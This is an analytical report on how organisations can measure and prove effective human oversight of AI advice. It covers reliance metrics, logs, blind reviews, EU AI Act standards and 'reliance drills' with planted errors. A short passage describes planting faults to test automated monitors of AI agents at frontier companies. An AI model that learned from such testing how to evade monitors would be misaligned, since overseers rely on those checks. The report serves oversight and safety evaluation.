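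Scores that combine following right advice with rejecting wrong advice can also mislead, because when advice is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

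Recording a decision before seeing the AI's advice can change the behaviour the office wants to measure. A caseworker who has just written "approve" may defend that answer or study the file more closely than usual. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it at once. The extra step also takes time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring doctors to make their own assessment first lengthened diagnosis without improving their oversight.

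*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gets around this problem in experiments without first decisions by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who decided the same cases alone. Suppose 60 per cent of caseworkers without AI approve an application, the AI correctly recommends approval, and 80 per cent of caseworkers with AI approve it. The advice could have changed the decisions of the remaining 40 per cent, and approvals rose by 20 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is half. This method shows the effect on a group but cannot identify which caseworkers changed their minds. The paper also uses "hit" for accepting correct advice, the reverse of Langer, Baum and Schlicker's approach, so readers need to check the definition before comparing hit rates between studies.

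Most experience with these measures comes from artificial settings. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI. A housing office cannot predict its own RSR from an RSR of 67 per cent among people judging hotel reviews.

### Advice from language models

The housing system gives one of two answers, but a language model may write a whole letter. Suppose a chatbot drafts a refusal that states the applicant's income, the relevant rule and the deadline for an appeal. The caseworker corrects the income but leaves the wrong deadline, so she has neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue that the older measures don't work in such cases. A conversation may have no single moment of decision, and an early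 suggestion can influence everything the person writes afterwards.

The paper on testing people's work with AI suggests using signal detection to measure what people do with each part of an answer. Correcting an unsupported statement counts as a hit, and changing a true one counts as a false alarm. If a letter contains ten true statements and two false ones, a caseworker who rewrites everything scores two hits but also ten false alarms, and so gets no credit for judgement. The paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that people cannot do well by distrusting whatever looks odd.

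Ibrahim and colleagues also propose *edit distance*, which measures how much a person changes between the draft and the final text. An office could calculate it automatically, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of its importance. Correcting one digit in the appeal deadline may protect the applicant's rights, so it can matter more than rewriting the opening paragraph to improve the style.

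Another proposal is to record whether people check an answer, for example by opening its sources or asking follow-up questions. This could reveal automation bias before the model gives a wrong answer or anyone is harmed, but it can't show whether people understood what they opened. *Is That Clear?* (2026) combines several signals, including how long people spent reviewing each response and how confident they were, from 0 to 100, in using it unchanged. Of the 540 responses, 360 violated a constraint, so the study had many chances to test whether people remained confident in a flawed answer. However, people had to wait at least 20 seconds before confirming that they had read a response, so the study could not detect anyone who would otherwise have skimmed it in less time.

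A *calibration curve* compares how often people rely on answers with how often those answers are right. If caseworkers use 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers about appeal deadlines but only 80 per cent are correct, they rely on it too much for that task, even if they use it sensibly for summarising files.

For questions without a single right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on a model and does not achieve the desired result. This measures what people care about, but it does not separate bad judgement from bad luck. A caseworker might follow sound advice on how to contact an applicant and still get no reply. Some results also take weeks to appear, and many other things may affect them in the meantime.

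### Which legal phrases the measures could support

None of the laws covered so far requires a particular measure of appropriate reliance or sets a pass mark for one. The table shows which legal wording each measure would be most useful as evidence for.

| Measure | What it needs | Main weakness | Legal phrase it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Advice and final decision | Cannot tell corrections from new mistakes | Power to "disregard, override or reverse" (AI Act, Article 14(4)(d)) |
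| Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′ | Also the right answer | Unreliable when a test contains few errors | "Effectively overseen" (Article 14(1)) |
| RAIR and RSR | Also the person's first decision | Leave out mistakes that person and AI share | "Over-relying on the output" (Article 14(4)(b)) |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Also a value for each result | Depend on an estimated ideal | "Prevent or minimise the risks" (Article 14(2)) |
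| Checking and editing of text | Drafts, final texts and activity records | Activity is not the same as understanding | "Meaningful human involvement" (UK law) |

The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes effective oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard, Office A has some evidence of effective oversight, because its caseworkers reduce errors from 100 to 90. Office B has evidence against it, although both offices could show that staff use their power to override.

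The British test of meaningful involvement, by contrast, applies to each decision. Office A's d′ of 1.58 suggests that its caseworkers look at relevant information, but they could achieve it by reading some files carefully and ignoring the rest. Office B's caseworkers could read every file and still judge them badly. An office's results therefore do not prove whether a person reviewed a particular application.

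None of these measures captures the other side of appropriate use, which is whether the office keeps to the system's intended purpose.

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without testable standards, an organisation could claim afterwards that almost any arrangement was the best possible. An office can better answer that charge if it sets its minimum before seeing the results and records its reasons than if it measures first and then declares the figure sufficient.

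## Proof from records, checklists and standards

A housing office's ordinary work already produces a good deal of evidence of how its caseworkers rely on the system, such as training records, logs, case notes and appeal decisions. These records are better at revealing poor oversight than at proving good oversight. If the log has no entry for opening the dismissal letter, the caseworker probably didn't read it, but even with an entry, she may have only clicked on it.

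Many organisations would first have to start keeping this material properly. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners for *From Obligation to Specification*, and found that organisations often lacked structured ways to keep traceable evidence of compliance. The sample was small and focused on people who specify and develop AI systems, so offices that only use them may be better or worse prepared.

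### One page of evidence

Suppose five caseworkers decided 2,000 applications between January and June. The system recommended 1,400 approvals and 600 refusals. The caseworkers rejected 140 recommendations, of which 100 were refusals and 40 were approvals. They followed the other 500 refusals and 1,360 approvals. With invented results, the office's evidence file might look like this:

| Evidence | Entry for January to June | What it supports | What it leaves open |
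|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight assignments | Five named caseworkers, who can change any recommendation without a signature | The office gave named people authority | Whether they use it |
| Training and competence test | All five passed a test on which records the system reads, one at the second attempt | They know the system's main limits | Whether they apply this in a busy week |
| System log | Recommendation and final decision for all 2,000 files; attachments opened in 470 of the 500 followed refusals | Caseworkers usually had the documents on screen | Whether they read them |
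| Time per file | Median of 14 minutes for refusals and 6 for approvals | Most files received enough time for some review | What the caseworker did in that time |
| Written reasons | In a check of 50 refusals, 41 reasons cited a fact from the file | Someone used the file to justify the decision | Whether the reason came before the decision |
| Blind second review | 8 errors in 100 followed refusals, 2 in 100 followed approvals; 93 of 140 overrides justified | Caseworkers made fewer errors than the system alone | Errors that the file does not reveal |
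| Later outcomes | 25 appeals against followed refusals, 15 successful | At least 15 refusals were wrong | What happened to people who did not appeal |

The office should note the software version beside each entry, because an update can change which mistakes the system makes.

The assignments and training records would look the same if the caseworkers accepted every recommendation without reading it. A record is useful evidence only if careful caseworkers are more likely to produce it than careless ones. Suppose a careful caseworker always opens the attachments and a careless one opens them half the time. The careless one would open them in ten files in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰), so such a run is strong evidence of care. But if caseworkers learn that managers track which attachments they open, the careless one can open every attachment without reading it, and the same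 run would be almost no evidence of care.

### What logs and written reasons prove

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, advises in a non-binding guide to human oversight that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person took. An office needs both to count how often staff override the system. However, an entry showing that a caseworker accepted a proposed refusal could mean that she read the file and agreed, that she read nothing, or that she disagreed but feared a reprimand.

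EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives two examples of this problem. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That rate could mean that officers deferred to the system or that its recommendations were usually right. In the Australian Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported incomes, employees were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets put volume before accuracy. An employee's approval was therefore poor evidence that she had checked the debt.

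Time per file has a similar weakness. Nobody can review twenty pages of attachments in 30 seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that a caseworker did not read them. But a long time does not prove that she read them, because she may have been phoning the applicant or have left the file open during a break.

Written reasons look more like evidence of judgement, but a caseworker can write them after she has made up her mind, or even after a complaint arrives. A time stamp that nobody can alter would show which reasons were added after a complaint. A reviewer has to judge the rest by whether they contain facts he can check, such as "the employer confirmed by phone on 3 March that she still works there", or only statements that would fit any file, such as "I agree with the recommendation". If a language model drafts the reasons from the file, even a specific fact is no longer good evidence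 that the caseworker read anything.

### A blind second review

In a sequential review, a second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, two people judge the case without knowing each other's decisions, which the EDPS considers less prone to bias from the first judgement. Parallel review also gives better evidence, because a second person who sees a colleague's refusal may defer to it just as the colleague deferred to the system.

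For its evidence file, the housing office randomly drew 100 cases where staff had followed a recommendation to refuse and 100 where they had followed a recommendation to approve, then added all 140 cases where staff had overridden the recommendation. It shuffled the 340 files and removed the recommendations and decisions before giving the files to experienced reviewers. The review took twenty minutes per file, or about 113 hours (15 working days) in total, plus time to settle disagreements.

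The office cannot simply add up the errors it found. Ten errors in 200 followed recommendations would suggest an error rate of 5 per cent, or 93 errors among all 1,860. But refusals make up half the sample and only about a quarter of the followed recommendations. The office therefore has to calculate each group separately:

- **Refusals:** 8 per cent of 500 is 40 wrong refusals.
- **Approvals:** 2 per cent of 1,360 is about 27 wrong approvals.

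That gives about 67 errors that the caseworkers missed. Of their 140 overrides, 93 were justified and the other 47 introduced new errors, so about 114 of their final decisions were wrong. The system alone would have made about 160 errors, the 67 they missed and the 93 they corrected.

The reviewers checked every override, so the improvement of 46 errors (93 justified overrides minus 47 unjustified ones) does not depend on the sample. An office with little money could therefore review only its overrides and still learn whether its caseworkers improve on the system. The estimate of missed errors is less certain because it comes from the sample. With 8 errors in 100 refusals, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent, or between 20 and 75 wrong refusals. If the reviewers also found that 80 of the 100 overridden refusals were wrong, the caseworkers caught between about half and four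 fifths of all wrong refusals.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and using the findings to improve the system and the training. The housing office could review the sampled refusals before sending the letters. If it found that the system had missed several recent job losses, it should search its other refusals for the same mistake. Correcting only the sampled files would make its figures look better without helping most of the people affected.

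### Outcomes of people the office refused

The office will probably find some wrongful approvals when it next checks tenants' incomes. It has no similar check for people it refused, and most of them will never contact it again. The bail study had the same problem with defendants whom judges detained.

The office can conclude little from the appeals in the evidence file. Fifteen of 25 appeals (60 per cent) succeeded, but people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Dividing the 15 successful appeals by all 500 followed refusals gives 3 per cent, but this assumes that everyone who did not appeal was rightly refused. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the office would know only that between 15 and 490 of the 500 refusals were wrong.

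The blind review narrows this range considerably, but the reviewers see only the file. If the warehouse worker's letter never reached the office, the reviewers would confirm her refusal. Phoning a random sample of refused applicants to ask whether their income had changed would reveal some of these errors and give those applicants a chance to be heard.

### Checklists and empirical tests

An office could instead work through a list of requirements. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer, Lazar and Baum place checklists at one end of a range and empirical tests at the other. A checklist turns Article 14 into questions, such as whether someone has told the overseer that she may trust AI output too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer these quickly and cheaply, but the answers do not show whether the overseer catches errors.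 It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist and where it should end, since it could also cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift.

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare several screen designs or ways of organising the work. These tests provide direct evidence, but they require researchers trained in psychology or in how people use computers. Results from one office may not apply to another, and an update or a change of staff can make them outdated. Reliable conclusions often require several studies, which a small organisation could hardly afford.

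Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems too narrow, because the housing office could confidently tick every box while its caseworkers repeatedly overlooked letters, and no test would follow. It would be safer to test before the system goes live and after major updates, and to use records from ordinary work to decide when another test is needed.

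In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) defend a more limited use of checklists. They acknowledge the criticism that people may equate a completed list with compliance, and they use theirs to start a discussion about which problems are serious. Such a discussion could help the housing office plan its oversight, but an inspector would still need other evidence that the oversight works.

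Recent attempts to turn Article 14 into practical measures tend to rely on checklists. AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare, and assigns 12 of them wholly or partly to the deployer. They include descriptions of how the deployer governs the system and how much autonomy it has. None records how well overseers performed, although the guide recommends assessing what staff learned in training and testing them with deliberate errors. A deployer could therefore complete its share of the list without including the results of those tests.

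The same preference appears in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), which separates *controls*, such as procedures and documents, from *tests* of how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. Three of those seven concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, which have little to do with a caseworker checking someone else's application. Another covers whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. An evaluator could check this by watching them work, but the paper classes it as a control, so reading the office's procedure might be enough.

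### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

European standards could settle some of these questions. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting them at the Commission's request. AESIA's guide cites one draft, prEN 18229-1, for oversight. That draft originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the organisations have since split it into three parts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 now covers only logging, and its draft went out for comment in May 2026. Part 2 covers transparency and Part 3 human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed all three as under development in July.

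DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In mid-November, DIN still listed it as a draft. The final version may not take much longer, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the main AI Act standards. To save time, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote if the first one is positive, and leave remaining comments for a later version.

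The contents of Part 3 follow Article 14 closely. DIN lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on bringing the system to a safe state. Deciding not to use the system, the first of the four acts in Article 14(4)(d), has no separate heading. Other clauses cover how quickly people have to react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and which measures the provider may leave to the deployer. One clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act expressly requires only awareness of it. That clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

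An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, may be more useful to the housing office than Part 3, which is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, describes ISO/IEC 42105 as guidance for all types of organisation. The draft of ISO/IEC 42105 went to a ballot in November 2025, and the document was still under development in July 2026.

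The Commission's guidelines have so far helped more with deciding which systems are high-risk than with proving good oversight. *EU AI Act* (2026), a June note from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the draft guidelines on classification. Official guidance on the high-risk rules was still incomplete in July. Article 96 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, specifically requires Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 25. It does not list Article 26, which contains the deployer's main duties, but the Commission is free to cover that article too.

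### What a standard proves, and who inspects

Before the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. After the citation, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that meets the standard also meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself.

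One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on providers' quality management, has reached that point. It took about three months from adoption on 12 July 2026 to citation on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the standard on human oversight took equally long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by the end of August 2027 for providers to benefit from it when the high-risk duties start in December.

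The presumption helps the software company much more than the housing office. In its request for the standards, the European Commission explains that the presumption applies to high-risk *systems* and to Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to assign competent, properly supported overseers is in Article 26. The amending regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), describes standards as "technical solutions for providers of high-risk AI systems". If the company follows the finished standard on oversight, the office has good reason to expect a working override button and clear instructions, but it would still have to show that its caseworkers have the time and authority to press the button.

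Nobody has to certify the office's oversight before it starts using the system. The company's design may also go without an outside check, because the Act lets providers of systems for public benefits assess their own compliance. The national market surveillance authority can later investigate both the company and the office, and the office has to cooperate. Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents kept under the Act. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system, but the article does not mention testing the caseworkers. Data protection authorities can examine whether a person really made the decision, as they did in the Uber case.

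The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much staff depend on the system, when they see its advice, whether the screen and the available time allow a proper review, and whether the workplace encourages them to disagree. The Act does not require deployers to commission such an audit. An office that did so and published the results would have stronger evidence than one that assessed itself.

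### Limits on monitoring staff

Employers can also use oversight records to monitor employees. Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A log that records every click and pause shows when a caseworker slows down, takes a break or struggles with her work.

The GDPR protects caseworkers as well as applicants. The office must have a specific purpose for collecting data about its staff, collect no more than that purpose requires, and tell staff what it collects. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored an engineer's messages and dismissed him for private use of the internet. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

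National law may also give staff representatives a say in monitoring. In Germany, a private employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor employees' conduct or performance, and staff councils in federal offices have a similar right. If the housing office used an AI tool to rate caseworkers from their logs, that tool could itself be high-risk under the AI Act, whose list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers.

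The office needs records of individual decisions, since an applicant may challenge hers and the British test of human involvement applies to each one. But it rarely needs to rank its caseworkers, and its sample is too small to do so fairly. With 100 followed refusals in the review, each of the five caseworkers has about 20. If they all miss errors in 8 per cent of cases, each has roughly a one in five chance of showing no missed errors, and a similar chance of showing three or more. A manager who praised caseworkers with none and penalised those with three or more would mostly be responding to luck.

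The office could therefore keep the details in each applicant's file and report results only for the whole team. It could also agree with staff representatives on when a manager may look at named records. The 30 refusals with unopened attachments would be a reasonable case for doing so. If most of them came from one caseworker, the office would need to know who she was so that it could reopen those applications and find out whether she had been careless or had too many files.

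## Testing staff with planted errors

A blind second review can show how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers accepted, but the housing office has to pay experienced reviewers to go through hundreds of files. The office can get an answer sooner by planting an error in a recommendation, because it then knows the right decision in advance and only has to check whether the caseworker notices it. Hunter and colleagues call this a *reliance drill*.

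### How a drill works

A drill deliberately makes a real AI system less effective, to test whether someone follows its advice on a problem that she would solve better alone. The investigator edits the advice by hand or has the language model insert the mistake. Hunter and colleagues' main example concerns doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails, and their procedure has five steps:

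1. **Choose the error.** It should be hard to spot at a glance but serious enough to matter. In a medical email, any mistake that could harm a patient will do. Where speed also counts, the organisation has to decide how inaccurate quick advice can be before slower human work is better. If it cannot decide, it can plant errors of varying severity and see which ones people miss.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic and the most dangerous. The email drill is fairly safe because the software can stop the message from going out and most patient emails are not urgent. Doctors could suspend drills in an emergency. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.
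3. **Run the drill.** The model puts a small medical inaccuracy into, for example, one email in every thousand. A doctor who tries to send it fails.
4. **Check for harm.** The investigators confirm that the error went no further. They also look for anxious staff, excessive distrust of the AI, and people who switch to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** A doctor who fails gets a warning, and one who keeps failing takes a course. If many fail, the organisation adds safeguards, reorganises the work or removes the AI.

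Hunter and colleagues call a person who fails the drill only "potentially" over-reliant. Their definition compares her performance with how she would have done alone, which the drill does not measure. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI-drafted notes. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. A physician who did not correct such an omission would fail a drill, although she might well have made it without AI. An investigator therefore needs to plant errors that competent staff rarely make alone, or also test staff without the AI.

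The email example also assumes that doctors send drafts largely unchanged. In live pilots, doctors seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The software would therefore have to check whether the planted error was still in the edited message. Even this check could mislead, since a doctor who cuts a paragraph because it is too long may remove a wrong dose without noticing it.

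Hunter and colleagues propose a trial but report no results. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice that included one or two planted errors, on which they would get feedback. The trial would test whether the planted errors and feedback reduced over-reliance, and whether they lowered overall scores by making students too suspicious of the advice.

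Researchers have since planted errors in many experiments. The Pakistani trial with 44 doctors was one of them, but it measured the harm done by wrong advice, not whether a drill improves later work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists laboratory studies that record whether people accept, copy, edit or correct wrong AI output. Workplace evidence is harder to find, even at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* how their organisation, Apollo Research, planted faults to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They write that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

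They propose planting faults throughout the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. A housing office that has a second person read every refusal could likewise count the planted errors that both people miss, since an error that the first caseworker misses does no harm if the second person catches it.

### Twelve errors a year

Suppose a doctor sends 12,000 AI-drafted emails a year. This is a heavy but possible load, since primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages a day, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. If one draft in every thousand contains a planted error, she will see 12 of them that year.

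If she catches all 12, her true miss rate could still be considerable. Let *m* be the share of such errors that she misses in the long run. Her chance of catching all 12 is (1 − *m*)¹². The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A doctor who misses 22 per cent of errors would therefore catch every planted error in about one year out of 20, and one who misses 10 per cent would do so in more than one year out of four. To bring the upper bound down to 5 per cent, a doctor would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row, which would take almost five years. If the investigator planted all 59 in one year, about one email in 200 would contain a deliberate error.

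Pooling results gives an answer much faster. Fifty such doctors meet 600 planted errors in a year. If together they miss 30, their miss rate is 5 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3.5 to 7 per cent. That is precise enough to detect a large change from one year to the next.

But the pooled rate would be the same whether every doctor missed about one error in 20 or 45 doctors missed none and the other five missed half. Individual results would reveal the second pattern, because a doctor who normally misses 5 per cent would almost never miss six out of 12. They would not be enough to rank the other doctors, because among 50 equally careful doctors with a 5 per cent miss rate, about 27 would miss nothing and six would miss two or more by chance.

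Pooling can also hide a high miss rate for a dangerous kind of error. If 60 of the 600 planted errors were wrong drug doses and those accounted for all 30 misses, the doctors would have missed half of the wrong doses, despite an overall miss rate of 5 per cent. An investigator who wants to report on doses separately has to plant enough wrong doses to estimate their miss rate reliably.

A doctor who distrusts and rewrites every draft would catch every planted error, so the investigator also needs drafts known to be correct. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses. In their example, 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimate sensitivity (d′) with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces this to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and measuring their rate takes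 many correct cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used such a mixture, with errors in three of five writing tasks, and so could count unnecessary doubts as well as missed errors.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long run a similar test during normal work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes. The software then records whether the screener spots it. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as a test that American regulators require. The EU regulation on aviation security, in the copy published by the Government of Gibraltar, also has a section on the method. Britain approves the fictional images, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016).

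The public can learn little about how well American screeners do. Airports had to send their results to a national database, but GAO's *Aviation Security* found in 2016 that many results were missing, partly because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and that the Transportation Security Administration analyse them nationally. HSToday reports that GAO withheld the screeners' scores because the data were sensitive, classified or possibly unreliable. GAO's recommendations covered the data and the follow-up to undercover tests, but not side effects such as whether fictional threats distract screeners or lead them to stop more harmless bags.

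So airports show that an organisation can routinely plant errors in live work, but not how much this improves detection. Their test is also safer than most reliance drills, because a missed fictional gun cannot get onto a plane, whereas a planted mistake in an email can reach a patient if the software fails to stop it.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted tests probably overstate how well staff normally detect errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The overstatement is greater if staff can recognise planted errors or know when drills take place. But if screeners can never tell which guns are fictional, their extra vigilance also applies to real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends exposing reviewers to planted faults partly to give them practice in checking.

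Medical laboratories are tested more strictly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American rules require them to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. This means only an outside body knows the right answers. In a reliance drill as Hunter and colleagues describe it, by contrast, the organisation could choose the errors, mark the results and decide what to publish.

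### What people learn from failing a phishing test

Many employers send their staff fake scam emails and train those who click the link. Hunter and colleagues consider these phishing simulations a model for reliance drills. Large field studies have tested whether the training works.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. The paper analyses eight months of phishing simulations in 2023 on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email saw one of four types of training page. In the control group, the link led only to an error message.

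Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email had a much larger effect. In the control group, 1.6 per cent of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once, so passing the early tests was a poor predictor of passing later ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

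One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed more of the non-interactive pages were *more* likely to click later.

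Most of the earlier studies that Ho and colleagues summarise found that such training helps people recognise and avoid phishing, but those studies mainly tested volunteers in laboratories. The few randomised studies in workplaces were less encouraging. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm. In a later, smaller study by the same group, trained employees improved slightly, but no more than employees who received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again.

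Reliance drills might teach people more, because checking advice is part of a caseworker's job and her supervisor can go through a letter she missed with her. Until a trial shows that they do, an office has better reason to use drills to find weaknesses than to fix them. If caseworkers keep missing dismissal letters, putting the letters on the decision screen may help more than another warning.

The phishing results also show how easily an organisation could manipulate its score. A manager who switched from the vacation email to the password email could report that failures had fallen from 31 to 1.6 per cent, although nobody had become more careful. An office that compares drills over time has to keep the planted errors equally difficult, or assign easy and hard ones at random.

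### Objections to deceiving staff

**Harm to the people affected.** A planted refusal could reach a real applicant if the software failed to hold it. The housing office can avoid this by using copies of closed applications on which independent reviewers agree about the right answer. It changes the names, attaches a wrong recommendation and adds the copies to the queue. A caseworker who discovers the test by trying to phone the applicant should pass. The test still takes time away from real applicants. At twenty minutes each, 100 copied files would take more than 33 hours, so the office should compare this with the time needed to review past decisions.

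**Deception.** Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that the hospital system ran phishing simulations, but not when. It also assured them that their results would not affect their employment. This seems a reasonable minimum for a housing office, because caseworkers can accept being tested without knowing which file is the test. Hunter and colleagues would also debrief people after each drill, whereas the hospital system only showed them the training page. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed phishing tests, but also studies that found stress and fatigue. An office that kept the whole programme secret would risk losing its staff's trust, and European privacy law limits covert monitoring.

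Planted errors make an AI look less reliable than it is, so they can make staff more suspicious of it than its true error rate warrants. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which errors were planted in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of an AI's outputs. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. The harm should be small if a drill plants one error in a thousand emails, but it could be large if half the advice in a training session is wrong. The debriefing should therefore include the system's true error rate.

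A drill also has to measure how often staff reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong AI advice in 9.7 per cent of all trials and correct advice in 20.8 per cent. A drill that scored only the planted errors would have missed the harmful overrides, which were about twice as common as the useful ones.

**Artificial errors.** As Gan and Gan point out, planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. A housing office that plants wrong payslip figures does not learn whether staff would catch errors in dismissal letters. It can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes by its own system that reviewers found in earlier files. In the emergency department study, for example, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the one who left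 it in was the least experienced. A hospital could plant that error in a test file, but it would still have no test for kinds of failure it has never seen.

Tests with planted errors can blame staff unfairly. Primary care physicians spend about an hour and a half a day on their 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds on each. A doctor who misses a wrong dose at that speed may be overworked rather than too trusting of AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply, so careful checking could use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

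Hunter and colleagues begin with warnings to individuals and consider changes to the organisation if many people fail. That order is risky when the numbers are small. Warning every doctor who missed one planted error would mean warning about 46 per cent of doctors in a year, even if all were equally careful and each missed only 5 per cent of the errors. An office could instead run the same drill under light and heavy workloads. If misses rise sharply with the workload, it should change the workload first and follow up individually only with people whose results chance cannot explain.

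### Whether a drill would satisfy the law

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor M-25-21 requires a reliance drill, although the Spanish supervisory agency's guide recommends testing staff with deliberate errors. Hunter and colleagues see Article 14's reference to over-reliance as a legal incentive to run drills. But the article governs how the provider designs the system, so what a drill shows depends on who runs it. If the software company tests typical caseworkers before the sale, their results are evidence of whether people can oversee the system "effectively". The housing office's own drill is better evidence of whether it has met its duty under Article 26 to appoint competent and properly supported overseers.

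Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how an organisation maintains that competence when AI does the routine work. In one study they cite, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their hospitals introduced AI assistance. The study was observational, so a loss of skill is only one possible explanation. A caseworker who can no longer calculate income by hand has little use for the power not to use a system. A drill with the system running would not reveal this problem, so the office would also have to give caseworkers some files without a recommendation. Gan and Gan point to American nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year.

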